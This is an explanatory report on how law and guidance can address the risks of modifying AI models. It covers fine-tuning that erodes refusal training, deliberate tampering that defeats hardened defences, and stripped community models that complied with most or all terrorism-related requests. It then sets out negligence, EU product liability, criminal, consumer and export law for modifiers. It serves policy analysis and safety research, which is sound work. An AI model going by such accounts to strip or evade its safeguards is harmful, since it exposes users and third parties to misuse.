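# Guidance and existing law versus binding rules for the risks of modifying AI models

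## What modifying an AI model means, and the policy choice it raises

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama are examples. Training such a model from scratch takes more money and computing power than most organisations have. Modifying an existing one takes far less, and thousands of firms, researchers and hobbyists do it. They train the model a little further on their own data or connect it to tools such as a web browser. The modified model may be better at its job than the original, but it may also be more dangerous because it can do more or refuses fewer requests.

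AI regulation has so far focused mostly on the organisations that train the original models. If others can modify those models and undo their precautions, governments need a way to deal with those modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the options open to the EU and the UK. A government can create new legal duties, either for the people who modify models or for the companies that supplied them, or it can publish guidance and rely on existing law to deal with any problems that result.

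### From the developer to the user

The upstream developer is the organisation that trains the original model. It buys or rents computing power from firms such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, assembles training data, and produces a file of weights, the learned numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. The model can then reach users in several ways. The developer may offer it through its own website or programming interface. A model hub such as Hugging Face may store the file for anyone to download. A host such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure may run the model on its own machines and sell access.

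A downstream developer, or modifier, is anyone who changes a model that someone else built. Williams and colleagues give the medical model Meditron, the chatbot Vicuna and the business product Agentforce as examples, and they include individuals working alone. Users, such as a finance company or a patient with a question about a prescription, are at the end of the chain. One organisation can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs a store for applications that other people build on them.

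Modifying an AI model means changing its weights, or the tools and programs around it, in a way that alters what the model can or will do. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a much smaller set of data. Scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged and adds software around the model that feeds it intermediate results, gives it a browser or lets several copies work together. This can turn a model that could only answer questions into an agent that carries out a task. Using a model as it comes, even for a specialised purpose, is not modification.

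Such a wide definition covers a great many modifiers. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. They also cite growth in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Both figures are old, and neither is a count of modifiers, since one hobbyist can upload fifty models and an Azure customer may modify nothing. They still show the scale a regulator would face.

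Most of these people have ordinary reasons for modifying a model. An upstream developer lacks the time and specialist knowledge to adapt its model to every hospital and law firm. Hedlin (2026) adds in an opinion piece, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that businesses want to train models on their own tasks while keeping proprietary data on machines they control. Some modifications improve safety, as when a security firm adapts a model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its clients' software. Any policy that discourages modification gives up some of these benefits.

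### Who keeps control after release

A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a host. The developer can see who uses the model and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. This remains true when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because the customer sends in data and the altered weights stay on the provider's machines.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the benefits and drawbacks of releasing such models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Users can run the models privately, adapt them, pay only for computing power, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or retire. Researchers can also do kinds of safety work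 on them that closed models do not permit. But on release, the developer permanently loses the power to monitor use, ban a user, repair a safeguard once someone has found a way round it, or take the model back.

Many people who use an open-weight model rent access from a company that runs it for them, often called an inference provider, rather than downloading it. That company can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them, much as a closed developer can, but a customer it turns away can go to another host or buy hardware to run the model. Upstream developers also commonly use licence terms to forbid attempts to get round their safety features. Once someone has downloaded the model, however, the developer has no technical means of enforcing those terms and often no way of learning that someone has broken them.

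Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. When a regulator in London or Washington wants to deal with a model's original developer, that developer will often be abroad.

### Weakened safeguards

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Training builds refusal into the model's weights, where fine-tuning can disrupt it. Filters and monitoring are part of the service that runs the model, so anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave them out.

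The early measurements date from 2023. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, summarised an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own public fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Nobody would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for anything serious today. The cost has stayed low for much larger models, though. In April 2026 an independent group evaluated Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model, and the computing bill for the fine-tuning part of its tests came to under $500, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

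The same 2023 research also found that training on entirely harmless data can weaken safeguards, which is more awkward for policy. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by fine-tuning four open-weight models of between 3 and 8 billion parameters on innocuous material (mathematics, computer code, general instructions, medicine, law). It compared how often each model refused harmful requests before and after training, averaged over seven standard tests. The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Training on mathematics lowered it by between 0 and 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by at least 26 points in every model. The effect of code varied widely, from a drop of 0.3 points in one model to 64.5 in another, which went from refusing 78 percent of harmful requests to refusing 14 percent.

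Researchers still dispute why harmless training does this. Some think refusal depends on a small part of the model's parameters, which training for almost any new task can overwrite, while others find that safety and skill are not so easily separated. The numbers also need careful interpretation, because each comes from a single run and the seven tests can give very different results. One medical version refused about 80 percent of requests on one test and 22 percent on another.

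*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, an April 2026 study of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions, found that ordinary fine-tuning changed measured safety a great deal but in no consistent direction. Models often improved on one test while getting worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found similarly uneven results in medicine, where several fine-tuned models had become less safe than their originals and one, UltraMedical, had become safer. Modification does not always make a model less safe, but these findings suggest that an upstream developer's test results are no longer a reliable guide once somebody has trained the model further. This matters for policy because rules based on testing the original model depend on those results carrying over.

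A modifier who tests a model only on its intended task can easily miss that it now refuses fewer harmful requests. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical examination held steady, but its refusal rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell 29.5 percentage points from 87 percent.

Deliberate removal of safeguards is a harder problem than the accidental loss discussed so far, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to build safeguards that survive tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such defences with a common set of trials on 21 open-weight models, including five specially hardened versions. Each altered model was scored from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. The paper counted only alterations that lowered the model's score on a general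 knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a model that has lost much of its ability poses little threat. All 21 models could be altered to score above 0.74 on the harmful requests.

Deliberate attacks did far more damage to one 8-billion-parameter Llama model than harmless fine-tuning did by accident. Harmless fine-tuning, at its worst settings, raised the model's average score to 0.35, and deliberate attacks raised it to 0.85. One hardened version lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but did not change the score after deliberate attacks. Another lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the hardening alone cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Some defences did much better against a deliberately weakened attack, but none held against a full-strength one. The same criticism appears in the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible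 to Simple Attacks* (2026).

This evidence has two limits. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although in preliminary trials, models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to alter. Hossain and colleagues also tested only defences that teach a model to refuse. Their results don't show how well it works to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether, which would leave nothing for a modifier to release. Claims of success in this field have tended to prove overstated when checked. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers found that the best resisted several hundred.

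Stripped models are also easy to obtain. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, described a pilot test in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. The test sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. Two were community versions from which third parties had removed the safeguards, and both were available from mainstream repositories at the time. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them. Hadley adds that stripping can damage a model's performance, so full compliance does not always mean competent help.

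### Added capability

Modification can also make a model better at something, which may help people who would misuse it. The figures that policy papers quote on this come from a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues summarise. The study measured improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that an unmodified model would have needed five times as much computing power in training to reach the modified model's test score. Most of the modifications studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training.

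Results like these worry regulators who use training compute as a sign of danger. If legal duties begin at a certain amount of training compute, a model just under that threshold can, after a modification that takes little compute, perform like one trained well above it. But the gain holds for a particular test. A model that matches one five times its size at using a search engine may not match it at other tasks, and figures from 2023 may not hold for later models and tests. More recent evidence on such modifications is piecemeal. In one case in Seth and colleagues, 1,035 past loan decisions were enough to raise a model's score for the quality of its credit decisions from 0.34 to 0.52.

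Unlike a lost safeguard, an added capability will not show up in tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It can also arise without anyone making a mistake. A firm that trains a model to find software flaws so that its clients can fix them has also produced a model that could help an attacker find those flaws.

The danger a modification can add depends on the model being modified, and open-weight models have been growing more capable quickly. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On long simulated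 attacks against a corporate network, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, though AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer trials. GLM-5.2 also cost less to run, at about $46 for one long simulated attack, compared with $85 for either closed model.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. It judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

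The lag matters because it is the time defenders have to prepare. A capability that appears first in a closed model comes with monitoring and a supplier who can cut people off. Some months later, a comparable capability arrives in a form that anyone can alter. AISI is cautious about projecting this lag forward. Its estimate covers only cyber capability, probably understates the open-weight models slightly, and does not show how soon they will match the sharp jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examines a newer open-weight model. According to CTC Sentinel, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. This wide gap in skill does not convert directly into a lag in months.

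### What is known of real harm

Despite all this laboratory evidence, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases when they looked for actual harm from modified models. The closest cases were sexual and political deepfakes. People have modified image generators such as Stable Diffusion in ways that make more convincing fakes possible, and fakes of real people have done damage, but nobody has established which of those fakes came from a modified model. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that some did.

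The evidence on terrorism is similarly incomplete. CTC Sentinel reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley does not attribute these cases to modified models.

To prove that modifying an AI model contributed to a crime, an investigator would have to show that the offender used a model, that somebody had modified it, and that the unmodified model would have refused or failed to help. The first step is often possible. The second is hard because press reports and court papers tend to name only a chatbot, and a model on a private computer leaves no log with any provider. The third may be the hardest because the safeguards on ordinary models also fail fairly often. In Hadley's pilot, only 57 percent of all responses were full refusals. Even proof that a terrorist used a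 modified model would therefore leave open whether the modification made the difference. A further question is what the model added to what a person could already do without it, which policy writers call its marginal risk.

The thin record is therefore weak evidence about how often modified models hurt people, because such harm could be rare or could happen without anyone being able to tell. The record does count against large disasters from modified models already being common, since investigators would examine the software closely after a disaster of that size.

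### Careful, careless and malicious modifiers

Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally erodes its safeguards, from malicious tampering, where the harmful behaviour is the aim. Policy also needs to distinguish between developers in the accidental group who check their work and those who do not.

A careful modifier tests the changed model for lost safeguards and new dangers, and repairs it or holds it back if the results are bad. This is feasible. Seth and colleagues repaired the model whose refusal rate had fallen to 14 percent after training on code, and the rate rose to between 68 and 99 percent, depending on the repair. They point out that the modifier is usually best placed to do this work, since the damage is in the modified model and the upstream developer may never see it.

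Even careful modifiers can miss harms or fail to repair them fully. The loan model's refusal rate on general tests of harmful requests fell by only 4 points, which a conscientious lender might well have accepted. But the model stopped refusing questions about fair lending altogether, and the share of its answers that offered a justification based on a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 67 to 96 percent. Repair brought the general refusal rate above its original level but reduced the share of discriminatory answers only to 83 percent. A modifier who has access to a closed model only through its developer's service may be able to repair even less.

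A careless modifier intends no harm but does not check whether the changes have made the model less safe. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that this takes unusual negligence. A small firm might adapt a model to its trade, confirm that it has become better at that trade, and start using it without testing its safety.

A malicious modifier wants the model to help with something harmful and sees its safeguards as an obstacle. Such a person will ignore advice on good practice or misuse it. The prospect of a lawsuit may not deter them much either if they are anonymous or judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the full harm.

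The lines between these groups are not always clear. Someone who strips a model's safeguards because its needless refusals are irritating, then posts the result for others to download, may mean no harm. They change the model deliberately but are careless about who will use it. The groups are also connected, because a malicious user who finds a weakened model on a public repository has no need to modify one. No one knows how many modifiers of each kind there are, and Williams and colleagues list mapping this population among the work still to do.

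### The policy options

Williams and colleagues sort the possible responses by whether a new duty would fall on the modifier, the upstream developer, or nobody. The first two responses involve binding rules, meaning new legal duties on developers that an authority enforces whether or not harm has occurred.

Rules on modifiers would let a regulator act directly against the person who raised the risk. They could be as light as registration or as heavy as compulsory testing. But modifiers are numerous and varied, and many are small firms or individuals for whom compliance is expensive and whom an authority would struggle to find. Any workable rules would have to apply to only a small subset of modifiers.

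Rules on upstream developers would require the original supplier to anticipate what others might do with its model. It might have to limit or monitor modifications, check who its fine-tuning customers are, or leave a margin in its safety assessments for later improvements by others. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, and several developers of closed models say they already do some of it. It is much less promising for open-weight models, because monitoring and customer checks do not work on a file that anyone can copy. The results of Hossain and colleagues also suggest that no one yet knows how to comply with a rule requiring refusal training to survive a determined modifier.

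The remaining option is to make no new rules about modification. As Williams and colleagues define it, a government adds no regulation of modifiers, or of upstream developers for what modifiers do, but can still use two instruments.

One is tort law, the part of private law that lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused it. In principle, it already requires everyone, including modifiers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Policymakers could clarify how this duty applies to modifiers. They could also change the law, for instance by having courts presume that a developer was responsible unless the developer shows otherwise, or by writing special liability rules for the AI supply chain. A legislature that did this would be making new law, so the label "no new rules" would be less accurate. Tort law would still differ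 from a binding rule in its timing, because a court acts after the harm, when an injured person sues.

The other instrument is voluntary guidance, meaning published advice, codes or pledges that carry no legal penalty of their own. A government could address it to modifiers, upstream developers or both, on matters such as documenting changes and reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues compare it to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of non-binding promises by AI companies. Voluntary guidance differs from self-regulation, in which firms or their association write the standards and apply them to themselves, although the two can look much alike in practice.

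These instruments can strengthen each other. Courts judge a defendant against a standard of care, the conduct they would expect from a reasonable person in the same position, and official guidance may influence where they set that standard. A government can also use guidance to try out requirements it might later make compulsory. Firms that expect binding rules to follow have a reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme early.

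The rest of existing law also stays in force, including negligence, product liability, and criminal, consumer and export law. For example, Williams and colleagues note that a modifier who fine-tunes a model on personal data in the EU must already comply with data protection rules.

They assume that governments will regulate the upstream developers of foundation models in any case, and they consider only what to add for modification. Under that assumption, making no new rules leaves a gap in the regulatory regime. In a country with no such regime, guidance and general law would have to address the risks of the original model too.

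They also don't recommend the option on its own. They want at least voluntary guidance, along with duties on upstream developers to plan for modification. They would impose duties directly on modifiers only if modified models turn out to cause enough harm despite the other measures. Establishing that would require tracing harm to a modification, which almost nobody has managed to do so far.

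## How existing law applies to a modified model

A court hearing a claim for compensation also has to trace harm to a modification, but it considers only one injury and one model. In most civil cases, it needs only to decide whether the modification more likely than not caused the harm. Negligence, product liability, criminal law, consumer law and export law can all apply to people who modify models, although lawmakers wrote most of these rules for other purposes.

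In a hypothetical case, a company with five employees downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on conversations between dieticians and their clients, and sells the result as a coaching app. Before launch, it checks that the app gives good nutrition advice, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A user asks for a plan to lose weight dangerously fast. The original model would probably have refused and suggested seeing a doctor. The app provides a plan, and the user follows it and suffers lasting heart damage.

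### The negligence claim against the modifier

In England and other common-law countries, the user must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the courts compensate.

The duty of care in a negligence claim is easy to establish here. Since the House of Lords decided *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932, manufacturers in England have owed a duty of reasonable care to the people who use their products. A company that sells health advice to the public can foresee that bad advice may injure a customer. A customer who had lost only money would have more trouble, because courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

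To decide whether the company breached its duty of care, a court compares its conduct with that of a reasonable company in its position. The court weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the cost of preventing it, and makes no allowance for inexperience. The company could have learned of the risk from published research, and comparing the model's refusals before and after training costs little, so it would struggle to justify skipping that test. Its best argument would be that few firms in its trade run one, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable. Official guidance can be evidence of this too.

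An earlier complaint would further weaken the position of whoever fine-tuned the model. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held that Google had to act once it knew that its search engine had automatically generated defamatory suggestions. They expect courts to apply the same principle to people who fine-tune generative models.

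Causation is harder to prove. The user must show that she would probably have escaped injury if the company had taken care by testing the modified model and repairing it. The original model's behaviour is a fair estimate of how the repaired model would have behaved. Suppose the original refused 87 percent of harmful requests and the modified model refused 57.5 percent, as in Seth and colleagues' experiment with medical consultations. Out of 200 such requests, the original would answer 26 and the modified model 85. If the modified model answers everything the original would have answered, the modification accounts for 59 of the 85 answers, or 69 percent, which makes causation more likely than not. If the refusal rate had fallen by only 5 points, the share would be 28 percent and she would lose, even though the company had been just as careless.

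Because the weights are public, her expert can download the original and put her exact request to both models several hundred times, so she need not rely on averages. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar comparison, in which the modifier alone is liable if the original does not produce the harmful output with statistical significance. But with enough trials, even a very rare failure becomes statistically significant, so a court would do better to compare how often each model fails. For closed models, whose old versions may disappear, Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified originals.

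The company could also argue that she would have found a similar plan elsewhere, or that she was partly to blame for following it. The second argument would normally reduce her compensation rather than defeat the claim.

Courts compensate people for heart damage and recognised psychiatric illness, but not for a weakened safeguard alone. Nobody has a negligence claim against the company until the app injures someone, however dangerous the app is.

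### The negligence claim against the upstream developer

The user may prefer to sue the upstream developer, which probably has more money, but its duty to her is less certain. The rule in *Donoghue* concerned goods that reach the consumer as they left the maker, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine them on the way. This model had changed since its release, and the company that changed it had ample opportunity to examine it. Her best answer is that the developer published the weights knowing people would change them.

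Hacker and Holweg think tort law can require developers to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse, and to warn about widespread modification. They cite a 1995 Ohio ruling that a product can be defective if its design doesn't guard against foreseeable misuse. But they would not generally hold a developer liable for risks that come only from how a customer applies the model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or to warn about limitations it knew of.

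A court would then ask what more the developer could have done. It could hardly blame the developer for lacking safeguards that survive any fine-tuning, because nobody has managed to build them. But the developer could have provided a clear warning and a ready-made refusal test for people who modify the model, and its failure to do so is probably the injured person's strongest argument. She could also argue that no reasonable developer would have released the weights at all. The court would then have to weigh her injury against the benefits of open release to everyone else, and courts tend to leave that judgement to legislators.

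If the original model also produced such plans fairly often, she could have a claim against both companies. If both contributed to the harm, they may be jointly and severally liable, meaning she can recover full damages from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. Hacker and Holweg tie each party's duty to the control it has, so the developer of a closed model would be more exposed to liability if it had done the fine-tuning on its own machines.

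In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot and against Google, as the alleged supplier of a component. The court decided only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, and the parties later settled. The case did not involve a model that a third party had downloaded and fine-tuned.

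### Misuse by someone else, and contract terms

Suppose a stalker uses the weakened model to write messages that trick a woman's friends into revealing her address, and then attacks her. In a common-law court, another person's free and deliberate act usually breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. The woman would reply that safeguards exist to prevent this kind of misuse, so the company should not escape liability because it happened. Her case would be difficult because English courts rarely hold one private party responsible for preventing another's crime.

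The upstream developer is further removed from the attack, because the modifier's conduct also comes in between. A deliberate modification is more likely than a careless one to break the chain of causation, so the developer's exposure to liability tends to shrink as the modifier's conduct gets worse. If someone stripped the safeguards on purpose, a victim may have no realistic claim against the developer and no way to find the person who removed them.

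Contract terms mostly move losses between the companies. Open-weight licences commonly exclude any warranty. Meta's Llama licence also requires the licensee to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if a third party sues over the licensee's use of the model. The injured app user never agreed to that licence, so it does not defeat her claim against the developer. But it makes it hard for the small company to recover its own losses from the developer. It may also let a developer that has paid her recover the money from the small company, though a company of five people with little capital may not be able to pay much.

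The app's terms apply to the victim, but under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 a trader cannot use such terms to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. If the upstream developer's licence forbids tampering with safeguards, the developer can sue a modifier who does so for breach of contract. The victim has no claim under the licence, although the developer may point to it as a precaution it took.

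### Product liability in the EU

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it was careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this rule to software. It covers products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, so courts have yet to rule on any claim under it. It does not cover an open-weight model released in the EU before then, but it does cover a company that first sells an app built on that model there afterwards.

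Under the directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it as a cloud service. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. They do not count information, such as an e-book or source code by itself, as a product. A file of weights by itself is not clearly either software or information, but the coaching app is clearly software.

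The app company is a manufacturer whether or not it modified the model, because it developed a product and sells it under its own name. Article 8(2) extends the same liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it, or puts it to its first use, in the course of business. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

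Open-weight models fit this test awkwardly. A developer that publishes weights for others to fine-tune has presumably foreseen fine-tuning, and if its risk assessment covers the likely loss of safeguards, the change may not count as substantial. Control is also difficult to apply, because it includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, and an open licence gives everybody permission to modify. Read literally, the definition could make the upstream developer responsible for changes by people it does not know. A court might avoid that result by holding that a general licence is not consent to any particular change. It could also rely on the other part of the definition, the ability to supply updates, since a developer can publish a new version but cannot install it on anyone's private copy.

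Hacker and Holweg propose setting the threshold by borrowing the concept of substantial modification from the EU AI Act, so that anyone who becomes a provider under that Act also becomes a manufacturer. They class light fine-tuning as insubstantial unless it raises the risk, and removing safeguards by altering the weights as substantial even when it takes little computing power. This is their proposed reading, not settled law. Under it, careless modifiers who skipped the test that would reveal the added risk could take on a manufacturer's liability without knowing it.

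A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets more help than in a negligence claim. Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company must then disprove it, and will have little evidence for this if it never compared its model with the original.

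Someone who counts as a manufacturer only because they modified a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This is harder to prove for a neural network than for a car because fine-tuning may change weights throughout the model, so the modifier would probably have to show that the original model failed in the same way. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is weak when a modification removes safeguards, because published research already describes that risk. The upstream developer, as the maker of a component, can argue that the defect came from the design of the finished app or probably arose after the developer released the model.

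The stalker's victim would also have a better chance here than in a negligence claim. If she can show that the app was defective and that the defect helped cause her injury, the stalker's part in it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. Contract terms cannot limit that liability either, though they can affect claims between companies. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplied a defective software component.

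The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover discrimination or defamation, so an applicant refused credit by a model like the lending model described earlier would have to use national law. Hacker and Holweg note that EU discrimination law does not require fault, so even a lender that had tested and repaired its model could be liable.

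Article 2 exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result for free is therefore probably exempt from product liability. Charging nothing does not by itself exempt a business, because commercial supply can be free of charge. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian app developer's account of the new rules, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably would not qualify for the exemption. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a paid product is responsible for the whole product, including the defect the hobbyist introduced.

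When the original developer is outside the EU, as with the leading Chinese open-weight models, the claimant can claim against an importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. A model that people download directly from a foreign repository may have neither. In practice, the European company that sold the product may be the only defendant the claimant can realistically sue.

### Transposition, and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

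Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, many were well behind. The law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn. Germany adopted its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry draft.

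Delay matters because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured user has to rely on older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Laws adopted on time will also differ in some respects. Finland's law, for example, leaves out the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany's keeps it. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effect on faulty software to become clear only with the first court decisions.

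Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* points out. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and lawyers dispute whether software on its own is a product under that Act.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The injured app user loses little, because the product liability rules give her similar help. Someone defamed by a model loses more, because in most national systems they must still prove fault. Hacker and Holweg say proving fault will sometimes be impossible when several companies have shaped the model.

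In October 2026, the European Parliament debated bringing the proposal back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not itself cover compensation for people who are harmed.

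### Criminal law and malicious modifiers

Criminal law can deter people who have no money to pay compensation, and police can identify suspects using powers that private claimants lack. Most of the relevant offences concern what someone does with a model. In the UK it is a crime to make or share indecent images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, and to create or share fake intimate images of adults without their consent. The US made it a federal crime in 2025 to publish intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. Prosecutors do not need to show that anyone modified a model or trace the harm to a modification, but these offences largely do not cover the person who adapted the model and gave it to others.

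The UK government has tried to close that gap for child sexual abuse material. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained a new offence aimed at AI models optimised to create such material, as Williams and colleagues note. Because the proposed offence concerns the model itself, police could act before the model had produced an image. The offence targets only models that have no legitimate use to protect, whereas a general-purpose model with weakened safeguards has many legitimate uses.

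Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or adapt a program or data intending that someone use it for hacking. A person who fine-tunes a model in order to break into computers could therefore commit a crime before attacking anyone. A security firm that trains a model to find its clients' vulnerabilities lacks that intention, but it could still commit an offence by supplying the model to others if it believed they were likely to use it for hacking.

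In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139 under American computer misuse law, and in February 2025 it named four alleged developers. Microsoft says members of the network used stolen credentials to enter customers' accounts on its AI service, bypassed the safeguards, and resold access to people who made fake intimate images. Unauthorised access was central to the case, but someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model on their own computer does not access anything without authorisation.

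### Consumer protection and export controls

Consumer law applies to businesses that mislead their customers. If the coaching company advertises that its app keeps all the safeguards of the original model without having checked, a regulator may be able to act before anyone is injured. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies directly for breaches of consumer law since April 2025. These powers depend on what a business tells consumers or how it treats them, so they do little about a private individual who posts a model for free.

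A California case involved model modification more directly. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes, relying partly on the state's unfair competition law. His office linked the spread of such images to open-source models that people had adapted to produce pornography. One operator settled in 2025. The city pursued the businesses that sold the service, so it did not have to find the people who had adapted the models. Neither this case nor Microsoft's establishes how much testing an honest modifier must do to protect the public.

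Export controls work differently because the government can require a licence before any transfer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Any products downstream developers had built on those models would have lost access to them too, whether or not the products posed a risk.

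An order like that depends on the supplier's control of a closed model. Khawam argues that export controls can still help with models whose weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. American export rules have long excluded most published software. A US order would also be very hard to enforce against someone abroad who modifies a Chinese model.

The table shows how these laws apply to careful, careless and malicious modifiers. Many entries depend on the country and on questions that courts have not yet decided.

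| Law | Careful modifier | Careless modifier | Malicious modifier | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Rarely liable, having taken reasonable care | Liable if the carelessness caused compensable damage | Liable in principle, but often anonymous or unable to pay | After |
| EU product liability | Liable for a defective product supplied commercially, even without fault | Same, with less evidence to offer in defence | Same, but non-commercial open-source releases are exempt | After |
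| EU discrimination law | Can be liable without fault | Can be liable without fault | Can be liable without fault | After |
| Criminal law on abusive images | Not normally reached | Not normally reached without knowledge or intent | Reached for making or sharing images | Usually after; before, under an offence aimed at the model itself |
| Computer misuse law | Not normally reached | Not normally reached without knowledge or intent | Reached for hacking and, in the UK, for adapting a tool for it | Both |
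| Consumer protection | Reached if a business misleads customers, even honestly | Reached if a business makes safety claims it has not checked | Reached mainly when selling to the public | Both |
| Export controls | Reached if a transfer needs a licence | Same | Same in principle, but hard to enforce once weights are public | Before |

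## When liability after harm is enough of an incentive

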